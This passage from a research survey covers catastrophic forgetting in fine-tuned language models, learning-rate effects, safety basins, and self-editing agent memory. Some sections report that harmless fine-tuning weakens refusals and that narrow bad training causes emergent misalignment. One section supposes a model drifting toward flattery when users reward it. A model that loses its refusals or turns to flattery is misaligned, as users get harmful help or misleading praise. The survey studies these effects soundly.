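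The experiments by both groups fit this account. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on general-knowledge questions. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on these questions by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the general-knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Chen and colleagues also tested whether other features of reinforcement learning explained the result. Removing an explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference in most cases, and with a simpler algorithm the model learned less but usually forgot almost as little. Fresh answers were not needed at every step, since supervised fine-tuning caused far less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers only at the start of each pass through the questions.

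Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, brings on-policy data to tasks for which a developer has only example answers. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, describe how it works:

1. One copy of the model, the student, receives a question and writes its own answer without seeing the example.
2. A second copy, the teacher, receives the same question together with the example answer. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next word.
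3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by reducing the KL divergence between them.
4. The teacher's weights then move a small fraction of the way, such as 1%, towards the student's.

The last step uses the same rule as the running estimate of delivery times, so the teacher changes slowly even if the student changes quickly. The student learns from the example, but on text it would have written itself. Training with SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning.

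Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from the training settings. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and tested it on six older abilities. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, the number of examples in each training step.

| Method | Learning rate (millionths) | Batch size | Tool-use score | Average on older abilities |
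|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 |
| Supervised, aggressive settings | 50 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| Supervised, gentle settings | 10 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 10 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 |

The gentle settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single answer. A developer who looked only at the new task's score would have chosen the aggressive settings and lost much more of the model's older ability.

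Joshi and colleagues also repeated the general-knowledge experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. With supervised fine-tuning at a learning rate of 50 millionths and a batch size of 128, the model lost 33 points on other tasks. At 10 millionths and a batch size of 16, it lost nothing on those tasks and gained slightly more on the new task than it had at the higher rate, about as much as with reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues took the higher rate from the training script that Chen and colleagues had released, but the paper by Chen and colleagues gives a rate of 5 millionths for this model, ten times lower. The severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues reported could therefore have come from either rate.

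These results show that supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause severe forgetting, but on-policy data can still help. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam and allowed a loss of at most 3 points on older abilities, SDFT improved the exam score by 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning by 7.3. SDFT also kept more of the older abilities across a wider range of learning rates, although it too forgot badly at high ones. When a Llama model with a billion weights was trained on general-knowledge questions, reinforcement learning gained more than gently tuned supervised fine-tuning and lost less. When the same model was trained to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning gained more than reinforcement learning (24.6 points against 21.6) but also lost more on other tasks (3.9 points against 0.3).

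The other researchers had also varied the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning at five rates from 10 to 90 millionths, with batch sizes from 16 to 128, and compared the best results of each method. That range includes the gentle settings in the table, yet supervised fine-tuning still caused much more forgetting. Their model was smaller, with 3 billion weights, and they did not test rates below 10 millionths. Chen and colleagues compared rates of 10 and 100 millionths. The lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model did not learn the new task as well, even after ten passes through the data.

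Another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests how the two explanations fit together. For the digit task, they calculated the set of correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so on-policy data isn't essential for limiting forgetting, at least in this small network. Its advantage seems to be that its answers are close to those the model already gives. A low learning rate helps in another way, by reducing the unrelated changes that come with learning a given set of answers.

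A lower test score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. At the highest learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks that required the model to write an answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, but by only 3 to 8 points on tasks with a fixed choice of answers. The model may have kept some of the knowledge but become worse at producing usable text. Knowledge also survived in the early networks, which quickly relearned what they seemed to have lost.

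Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that a developer could check during training without testing old abilities. They tracked how far the weights had moved and the error on the new task, but neither measure distinguished the disastrous runs from the harmless ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight movement predicts forgetting poorly.

### No learning rate is safe for every model and task

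A learning rate of 10 millionths was the gentle choice for Qwen2.5-7B, but it can severely damage another model. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of judging an author's stance in Chinese text. They then measured how many of the model's previously correct answers on four unrelated tests were still correct.

| Learning rate (millionths) | Change in new-task score | Old correct answers kept |
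|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +12.0 | 97% |
| 0.3 | +3.3 | 95% |
| 1 | +10.5 | 90% |
| 3 | +9.7 | 82% |
| 10 | −2.1 | 33% |

The new-task figures are averages of only two runs, and the runs at 0.3 millionths varied so much that the dip there may be chance. The fall in the last column is much clearer. At 10 millionths, the model lost two thirds of its old correct answers and did not learn the new task. Yet when Cho and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on the same task at 10 millionths, its score on that task rose by almost 28 points and its average on the four old tests fell by only about 4.

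The amount of training data and the task also matter. In another set of experiments, Cho and colleagues trained three models on each of two tasks, using only 256 examples. At a learning rate of 10 millionths, every model got worse at whichever task it was trained on. At 1 millionth, Qwen3.5-4B improved on both tasks, but the effect on its older abilities depended on the task. Its score on one set of arithmetic problems rose by about 6 points after medical training and by about 1 point after the Chinese task.

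Average scores can also stay almost the same while many individual answers change. After one round of medical training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on four old tests rose by only 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of its answers had gone from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. About one answer in fourteen had changed its correctness, which would matter to someone who relied on particular answers.

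The best rate may differ even between moments in the same training run. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, start from a limit on how much one step can increase a model's error on old tasks. The increase depends on the size of the step, which is the learning rate multiplied by the size of the gradient. Under their assumptions, the gradient can be no larger than a constant multiplied by the square root of the current loss. For small steps, this gives

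forgetting in one step ≤ constant × learning rate × √loss

Their method, FINCH, sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√loss to keep the right-hand side level. At a loss of 4, the rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. Training therefore starts with small steps and takes larger ones as the model learns the new material. This fits Rofin and colleagues' observation that most of the difference in rotation arises early.

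Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 83.5% accuracy but lowered the model's scores on four general tests by an average of 9.6 points. With a small learning rate, it lowered them by only 1.5 points but reached 65.8% accuracy. FINCH reached 83.3% accuracy with no average loss on the general tests. Across six combinations of model and task, it reduced forgetting by 93% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

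That figure probably overstates FINCH's advantage over well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary fine-tuning by its score on the new task alone, which Joshi and colleagues found causes needless forgetting. A learning rate between the chosen rate and the small one might have given a better balance. The mathematical limit is only an upper bound, and it applies to a simpler training algorithm than the experiments used. Still, the results show that a developer can reduce forgetting considerably by changing only the size and timing of the steps.

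### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

The same settings affect whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning often weakens these refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the loss of safety as an inevitable result of improving a model's capabilities through fine-tuning, and offer a mathematical theory of its limits.

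In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) dispute that fine-tuning inevitably makes a model less safe. They fine-tuned Llama models on three collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them requests designed to draw out harmful replies. With poorly chosen settings, 16% of the replies were unsafe. A better choice of learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps reduced this to about 5%, and the models remained as useful as before.

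Kim and colleagues then kept a running average of the weights during training, much as SDFT does for its teacher. Averaging smooths out sudden changes in the weights and keeps the model closer to where it started. They found that this preserved the original model's safety better than existing methods that require extra safety data.

The experiment changed several settings together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the learning rate. The measure was also crude because a program judged replies by looking for keywords. A reply can contain the words of a refusal and still give harmful help, or refuse in words that the program does not recognise.

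Good settings may not preserve a model's older abilities on every task. Joshi and colleagues included refusals among the older abilities they tested and chose their settings to balance old and new performance. After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling harmful requests fell only from 77 to 75. After training on bar exam questions, it fell to 65 with supervised fine-tuning and to 71 with SDFT. Neither set of questions was meant to teach the model which requests to refuse.

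## Why behaviour can hold steady and then change suddenly

Damage from fine-tuning does not always rise in proportion to the learning rate. When Cho and colleagues raised the rate for Qwen3-1.7B roughly threefold at a time, the model's loss of old correct answers grew gradually and then jumped at the highest rate. The experiment does not show what caused the jump. Possible causes include training steps too long for the shape of the loss function, random noise that carries the weights out of a stable region, and small weight changes that switch the model from one answer to another.

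### When a training step is too long

In the simplest case, a model has one weight and its loss is a U-shaped curve. Let w be the weight's distance from its best value, and let the loss be 5w². The gradient is then 10w, and the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes, is 10. One training step changes the error from w to

w − learning rate × 10w = (1 − 10 × learning rate) × w

A learning rate of 0.05 halves the error at every step, and a rate of 0.1 removes it in one step. Above 0.1, the weight overshoots its best value, but it still ends up closer than before as long as the rate is below 0.2. At 0.21, it ends up further away after each step.

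| Learning rate | Each step multiplies the error by | Size of an error of 1 after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 117 |

Raising the learning rate by about a tenth, from 0.19 to 0.21, is enough to make learning fail. In general, the error shrinks only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest is called its sharpness. A rate of 0.21 would be safe in a direction with a curvature of 1, where each step multiplies the error by 0.79. One sharp direction can therefore make training unstable while the model learns normally in all the others.

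*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 discovery by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues that real networks can keep learning at this limit. Once sharpness had risen to the limit, it hovered there while the loss kept falling unevenly. Cohen's group called this state the edge of stability.

Cai and colleagues looked for this edge at more than 3,000 checkpoints of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at various learning rates. At many checkpoints, the actual rate was close to the highest rate at which the simulation stayed stable. In one example, the simulation diverged at 1.2 times the actual rate. Models moved away from the edge when the learning rate became small enough. In a run with a peak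 rate of 0.04, about ten times the estimated limit, the model finished training with a higher loss.

The approximation fails because the real loss curves differently further out, so a model that overshoots can land somewhere else instead of diverging. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes how too large a step can "catapult" a model out of its region, after which it settles in a flatter one. This may be worse for users than an obvious training failure, because the model may fit its training data well and still behave differently.

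### When noise carries the model away

Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its gradient is noisy. If the loss has two valleys with a ridge between them, training moves the weights downhill on average, and only a long run of unusual batches can push them over the ridge. Smaller steps require a longer run, which is far less likely.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, proved how strongly the time depends on the learning rate. They calculated the expected number of steps that training needs to reach the lowest valley. The time spent escaping from the deepest trap along the way dominates the total. If the noise follows a bell curve,

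expected steps ≈ exp(2 × height of the barrier / (learning rate × variance of the noise))

Suppose that the barrier is 0.05 high, the noise has a variance of 1, and the developer runs one training step an hour.

| Learning rate | Expected steps | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 485 million | about 55,000 years |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | about 2.5 years |
| 0.02 | about 150 | about 6 days |

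If the developer kept the learning rate at 0.01 but ran a step every minute, which is sixty times as often, the expected escape time would also fall by a factor of sixty, from 2.5 years to 15 days. Doubling the learning rate instead would cut it by a factor of about 150. For this kind of change, the size of the steps matters far more than how often they happen.

Azizian and colleagues checked the formula by simulating a two-weight model whose loss has three valleys, 500 times at each learning rate. The average time grew exponentially as the rate fell, closely matching the theory. In an earlier paper, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024), they compared the learning rate to a temperature that determines how easily a model moves between regions. Noise also affects where the model spends most of its time, so that region does not always have the lowest loss.

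The formula assumes a constant, sufficiently small learning rate and noise that averages out to zero and is rarely extreme. It gives the time to reach the lowest valley, though *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) derives a similar result for leaving the region around a stable point. It also assumes that the loss function never changes, which is unrealistic for a system that keeps learning from new data. If users steadily reward flattery, the new data may remove the ridge and create a slope that leads straight to flattery. Doubling the learning rate would then only roughly halve the time this takes. The exponential effect also disappears if a network's loss has no inferior valleys, because there is nothing to escape from.

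### Safety and capability basins

The distance that the weights move predicts behaviour poorly, partly because a model can behave almost identically throughout a region of weight space and very differently just outside it. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of popular open models. With a little noise, the models stayed as safe as before, but beyond a certain distance their safety collapsed. They called the stable region a safety basin. Other abilities had no such region and declined gradually as the noise increased.

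Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found plateaus for other abilities too. They moved the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in random directions and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed exactly the same within a region around the original weights, called a basin, and collapsed beyond it. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for programming was smaller than the one for safety, while Mistral's safety basin was much smaller than theirs. The same amount of random change could therefore make one model lose its programming ability and another stop refusing harmful requests.

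When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction instead, even the shortest move they tried destroyed every ability they measured. Both results can be true if, for example, only one direction is harmful. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random move typically goes only about 1/84,000 of its length in that direction (84,000 is roughly the square root of 7 billion), while a deliberate search can find a move that goes entirely in that direction.

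Fine-tuning falls between these extremes, because training chooses its direction but does not usually aim to do damage. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B:

- The direction of an official update, presumably trained on data similar to the original, had a basin much like the random ones.
- Training on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions that differed more from the original data, led in a direction with a narrower basin and steeper sides.
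- Ten steps of training on harmful examples led in a direction where refusals collapsed quickly, although the scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up.

The third case would be hard to notice for a developer who tested only the model's usefulness.

Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on how much damage a weight change in any direction can do to a copy of the model with random noise added to its weights. If that copy passes 90% of safety tests with a typical noise of 0.003 per weight, the guaranteed pass rate falls to 50% once fine-tuning has moved the weights a total distance of about 0.004. The noise alone moves them about 250. Adam, a common training method, changes every weight by the full learning rate in its first step, so at a learning rate of 0.00001, that step alone moves the weights about 0.8. The guarantee is therefore far too weak to cover ordinary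 fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues found that basins grow wider as pretraining continues, which seems to conflict with Rofin and colleagues' finding that later checkpoints are sharper and forget more. Both can be true, because a basin can widen in most directions while becoming steeper in a few, and fine-tuning may follow one of those steeper directions.

### Sudden answers from gradual change

Part of the suddenness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose the probability that a model refuses a certain request is 97%, 92%, 82%, 62% and 38% after five successive updates. If the model always gives its more likely reply, it refuses after each of the first four updates and complies after the fifth. A pass/fail test shows no change and then a complete reversal, even though the probability of refusal fell with each update.

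Chen and colleagues found that their basins appeared mainly on pass/fail tests. When they used the probabilities the models gave to answers instead, the loss was smooth. They argue that the basins are more than a side effect of scoring, because the models often worded their answers differently inside a basin while the final answer stayed correct. This shows that answers can stay correct through a good deal of rewording, but not how close a model is to giving a wrong answer, since a pass/fail score is the same for a narrow success and a comfortable one.

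The same issue affects research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Edward Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour. Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce it by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At intervals, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the answers that another model judged coherent but harmful.

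The first round of risky advice quickly made the model misbehave. Safe advice then seemed to stop the misbehaviour within 40 examples, and the model seemed to keep behaving well through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the second round made the model misbehave again, so the apparently sudden and lasting change had depended largely on a superficial difference in length.

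Two other studies found more gradual change. In one of them, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misbehaviour increased gradually, and roughly logarithmically, as the model's training loss fell. They also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None produced a clearly better-behaved model with an equal or lower training loss. Rofin and colleagues, by contrast, found that the learning rate affected general abilities even at equal loss. However, Zhang and colleagues varied how the rate changed over time in one fine-tuning task, so they may have missed effects that a wider range of rates would show.

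*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoided the problem of thresholds by comparing the probabilities that a 14-billion-weight model gave to fixed bad and good answers. This measure changes even when the model's replies stay the same. A count of bad replies is cruder, because the judging model used only about ten different scores and the count depended heavily on how often it gave one of them. Such a count can jump without a jump inside the model. Users still experience the reversal, though, because they receive replies rather than probabilities.

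### Policy churn

An agent's individual choices can also change constantly while its overall performance stays level. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. These agents estimate the value of each possible action and normally pick the action with the highest estimate. After a single update, the preferred action changed in about 9% of game situations for one type of agent and about 6% for another. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations, the median guess was 1,000.

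If each update changes the preferred action in 9% of situations, chosen at random, then within ten updates it will have changed at least once in 61% of situations. Many of these changes reverse earlier ones. Over 10 million updates, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times. Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions.

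One reason is that an agent's value estimates for its two best actions are often close. If it values moving left at 5.01 and moving right at 5.00, an update that raises the second estimate by 0.02 reverses its choice. An algorithm that widened these gaps reduced this churn substantially. Churn also fell sharply when the researchers froze the network's inner layers and let only a linear part keep learning. This fits the explanation that forgetting happens because lessons share weights and so interfere with each other.

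Churn makes agents try different actions, and many agents learned well without any other source of exploration. But *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in an agent's estimates and choices can feed into each other and bias later updates.

These rates do not carry over directly to language models, which often choose words at random according to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. Still, one of the models that Cho and colleagues fine-tuned showed a similar pattern. Many of its answers changed between right and wrong while its average score barely moved.

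### Looking for warning signs

A useful warning would appear before behaviour changed and distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. One candidate was a sudden change in the extra weights that Turner and colleagues trained. Rao and colleagues measured how sharply the path of these weights turned over every ten training steps. They found a spike around step 200, but misbehaviour rose at a different time. Later rounds of training produced many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse.

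Kalra and colleagues propose a more promising measure. They take the next training step on the new data, try it at different lengths without keeping the result, and find the shortest length that raises the model's loss on old data, which takes only five or six quick checks. They used it on OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to decide how much general text to mix into its mathematics training. By this measure, a mix with about 70% general text would allow the largest steps without harming any of the tasks they checked. When they trained the model on various mixes, the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge was about 60% general text at a learning rate of 0.00003. Mathematics scores were usually highest when the steps exceeded the measured limit, but general knowledge got worse.

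The measure is limited as a warning because it covers only the next step, and damage can build up over many steps that each seem harmless. It also tracks the average loss on whatever old data the developer supplies, so it could miss a change in refusals if that data contains few dangerous requests.

Nadaf found that the direction of the first training step predicted fairly well which test questions would drift most towards bad answers, up to 375 steps later (correlation 0.77 to 0.80). But it mostly predicted how easily each question's answers move under any training. Training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material both pushed the model towards bad answers on average. A judging model rated 4.5% to 8% of the actual replies as bad after training on the teaching version, slightly more than the 1.8% to 5.2% for the original version.

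An early signal can also precede an improvement. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) tracked a measure of how an image model organises what it has learned. After one run switched to very small batches, the measure distinguished it from a normal run within 25 batches, while the difference in training loss was still indistinguishable from noise. The altered run later grouped images more accurately.

Until a more reliable signal exists, a developer can at least record probabilities as well as pass/fail results. For the model that refused four times and then complied, these records would have shown the probability of refusal falling from the first update to the last.

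## Learning through prompts and memory while the weights stay fixed

A developer can avoid weight-level forgetting altogether by never changing the weights. The agent then learns by changing its harness (the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model). For example, a coding agent might write a note for later sessions that a company's tests fail unless a certain service is running. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, express this kind of learning as

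next harness = f(current harness, experience so far)

where f is the procedure that turns experience into edits. Usually a language model does this job, by reading records of past work and proposing changes. The weights do not appear in the formula.

An early example was *CLIN* (2023), an agent that repeated simulated science experiments and updated a written memory after each attempt. It scored 23 points higher than an earlier agent that also reflected on its mistakes. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now have built-in memory, which *SCLATE* (2026) compares with add-on memory systems.

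Editing a harness is much faster than training. Chen and colleagues point out that retraining a large model after every session would cost too much. Fine-tuning on a few recent interactions also tends to damage general abilities. Adding a note costs little, and the note takes effect in the next session. The memory system *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) starts turning experience into reusable skills once five sessions are queued.

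A text edit is also easier to reverse than a change to the weights. *MRFoundry* (2026), an agent system for medical imaging research, keeps the original record of a lesson even after new evidence replaces the lesson. However, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and other stored state, describes rollback as "the rarest capability". The content of a deleted note can remain in a summary the agent wrote from it, and restoring an earlier version of a file does not cancel a purchase the agent made because of the later version.

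### An experiment with changing tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents that edit their own harness can learn new tasks without getting worse at others. They used one model with frozen weights, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and three sources of tasks: questions that require a database query, requests that require calls to software tools, and simulated science experiments. The agent worked through blocks of 50 training tasks of one kind. After each task it learned only whether it had succeeded, and nobody told it when the kind of task changed. There were four sequences, or streams:

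- In topic drift, the agent answered questions about three databases in turn, on motor racing, a programming community and thrombosis.
- In workflow drift, the tools stayed the same but the right procedure changed. At first, users left out details that the agent had to ask for. Later requests were complete, and the scoring penalised needless questions.
- In domain drift, the agent moved from science experiments to complete tool requests and then to the racing database.
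- In compound drift, it went through the programming database, the racing database, requests with missing details and complete requests.

Three ways of updating the harness were tested on each stream. ReasoningBank stores lessons from each finished task and, for a new task, retrieves those from the most similar earlier one. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, which the model reads on every task. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit a whole workspace of prompts, memory files, skill files and control code. Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if accuracy improves on validation tasks of the current kind.

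After every block, Chen and colleagues tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind in the stream. They defined two scores for each kind of task:

plasticity = accuracy at the end of its own block − accuracy before any learning

stability = −(interference + forgetting)

For each kind of task, interference is the average drop below starting accuracy in tests given before that kind has had its own block. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy from the end of that block to the end of the stream. Improvements count as zero in both measures, so the best possible stability score is zero.

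In workflow drift, for example, GEPA raised accuracy on requests with missing details from 53.8% to 69.3%, but accuracy fell to 56.3% by the end of the stream. Plasticity was therefore +15.5 points and forgetting was 13.0 points. On complete requests, plasticity was +6.5 points and there was no forgetting. Averaged across the two kinds of request, plasticity was +11.0 points and stability was −6.5 points.

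The averages over all four streams, in percentage points, were:

| Method | What it changes | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Retrieved lessons | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | Shared prompt | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | Whole workspace | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

GEPA learned almost twice as much as ReasoningBank and lost more than twice as much, but still finished ahead. Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. Meta-Harness fits this pattern less well, since it learned less than ReasoningBank and was also slightly less stable. It appeared very stable in topic and workflow drift because its validation check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without the check, its stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in topic drift and from −0.5 to −5.5 in workflow drift.

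Some of the trade-off comes from how plasticity and forgetting are scored. A method that has gained 15 points has more to lose than one that has gained 2, and a lucky result at the end of a block raises both scores. Most accuracy figures come from 400 attempts (50 tasks, eight times each), so a difference of a point or two on one kind of task may be chance, though some of the changes were far larger.

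### An agent that learned to ask questions and then stopped

Before it was trained on requests with missing details, the agent called tools without the necessary information in more than 90% of these tasks and asked the user for it in about 4% to 6%. In workflow drift, training on 50 tasks with GEPA raised the asking rate to 29.8%, which produced the 15.5-point gain.

The next 50 requests had no missing details, so asking for more information didn't help and could make the agent fail. GEPA rewrote the prompt to make the agent call tools directly. When Chen and colleagues tested the agent again on requests with missing details, it asked in only 11.2% of them, and its gain had shrunk to 2.5 points.

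Meta-Harness had a larger reversal in compound drift. It wrote a rule against guessing into its prompt, memory and skill files, and the agent then asked for clarification in 60.8% of the tests. During the block of complete requests, a single accepted edit overwrote all three files with instructions to use the tools immediately, and the clarification rate fell to 8.5%. Storing the rule in three places didn't protect it, because the same process could edit all of them.

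An agent could do well on both kinds of task with one rule, asking when a necessary detail is missing and otherwise proceeding. But while every request is complete, the feedback gives the agent no reason to keep the part about asking. The linear model of catastrophic forgetting lost its old answer for the same reason.

### Why a shared prompt affects every task

The model reads the same prompt for every task, so a rule learned from one kind of work applies to all the others. By the middle of compound drift, the agent had seen only database questions, and both GEPA and Meta-Harness had filled the prompt with instructions to inspect files and test commands. Accuracy on requests with missing details, which had not yet appeared in training, fell by 6.8 points under GEPA and 4.8 under Meta-Harness. The instructions led the agent to search for the missing information with its tools when it should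 have asked the user.

Chen and colleagues inferred this cause from reading the prompts. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with a learned rule for repairing answers. The rule could improve overall performance when the agent retrieved it only for the relevant kind of task, but it caused losses when the agent retrieved it for every task.

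New rules in a shared prompt can also displace old ones. When the tasks in compound drift changed to tool requests, GEPA condensed seven database sections totaling 3,386 characters into one of 1,034. The agent's 4-point gain on the racing database had disappeared by the end, but its gain on the programming database fell only from 7 points to 6, so shortening the instructions did not always remove what mattered. In domain drift, GEPA happened to add new sections and keep the old ones word for word. The prompt grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters, and the agent forgot nothing.

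Mixing old and new tasks, a common remedy for forgetting when a model's weights are being trained, did not work reliably with fixed weights. When Chen and colleagues mixed all four kinds of task in the compound stream, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9.

### How retrieval finds the wrong memory

ReasoningBank keeps the prompt fixed and adds a retrieved entry only to tasks that resemble the one the entry came from. To measure resemblance, it converts each task description into a vector (a long list of numbers) and calculates the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

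In domain drift, this kept the lessons apart. The closest match from the same kind of task had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for other kinds. Once the store held lessons for a kind of task, the agent never retrieved one from another kind, and it forgot nothing. Until then, it always retrieved an unrelated lesson, because ReasoningBank takes the closest match however poor it is. Requiring a minimum similarity could prevent some of these errors.

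No minimum similarity score could separate complete requests from requests with missing details, because the two kinds involve the same tools and use almost the same words. The average similarity between the two kinds (0.835 to 0.840) was nearly the same as the average within each kind (0.834 to 0.837). By the end of workflow drift, the agent retrieved a lesson from complete requests in 52% of its tests on requests with missing details. Its gain on those tests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5, even though the older lessons were still stored. Chen and colleagues call this retrieval collision.

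A badly chosen memory can do harm because models tend to imitate what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles one in a retrieved record, the agent's output is often very similar to the recorded output. They call this "experience-following".

The form of a memory affects how well it transfers. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, first had an agent put household objects in given places, then had it clean objects before placing them. When the agent stored full records of its past actions, it succeeded in 80.5% of the cleaning tasks if it had practised only those, but in 71% if its memory also held records of the earlier task, which had no cleaning step. When it stored short written lessons instead, experience of the earlier task raised its success from 65.5% to 72%.

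An agent with a memory can improve a lot from earlier experience and still do no better than it would without the memory. In a different simulated environment, Hu and colleagues stored each lesson separately, and earlier experience raised success on a later task from 32% to 47%, but the agent succeeded 49% of the time without any memory.

### Damage from rewriting the same memory

Frequent memory updates can do harm even if the tasks never change. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual reasoning puzzles that it already solved every time without a memory, and had it write general lessons from them. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, but its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle.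 Each rewrite could drop a useful detail or introduce a false rule, and later rewrites built on the result.

In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles to 38.5% after ten. More capable models also declined when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so it still benefited overall. Choosing the best score afterwards exaggerates such declines, but it cannot explain why GPT-5.5 ended up below its score without memory.

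Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only when there is a good reason. This seems to conflict with the result from Hu and colleagues, whose agent did better with short lessons when its task changed. The details in a full record help if the same task returns, but they can mislead the agent if the new task only looks the same.

### Comparison with AgentCL

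In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built streams of programming, research and language reasoning tasks in which parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures would be useful later. They compared these with ordinary streams, which did not guarantee such reuse. The streams designed for reuse showed more clearly which memory designs learned well. In ordinary streams and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

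Both studies show that stored experience can harm performance and that its value depends on how tasks relate to one another. ReasoningBank's modest average gain is also consistent with the limited gains that Shu and colleagues found in ordinary streams. But AgentCL tested memory designs, not the rewriting of a shared prompt, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that GEPA learns more and loses more. *Continual Learning Bench* is another reason for caution about elaborate memory systems. Across six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting, leaving past experience in the model's context worked better than using dedicated memory systems.

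### Frozen weights do not fix behaviour

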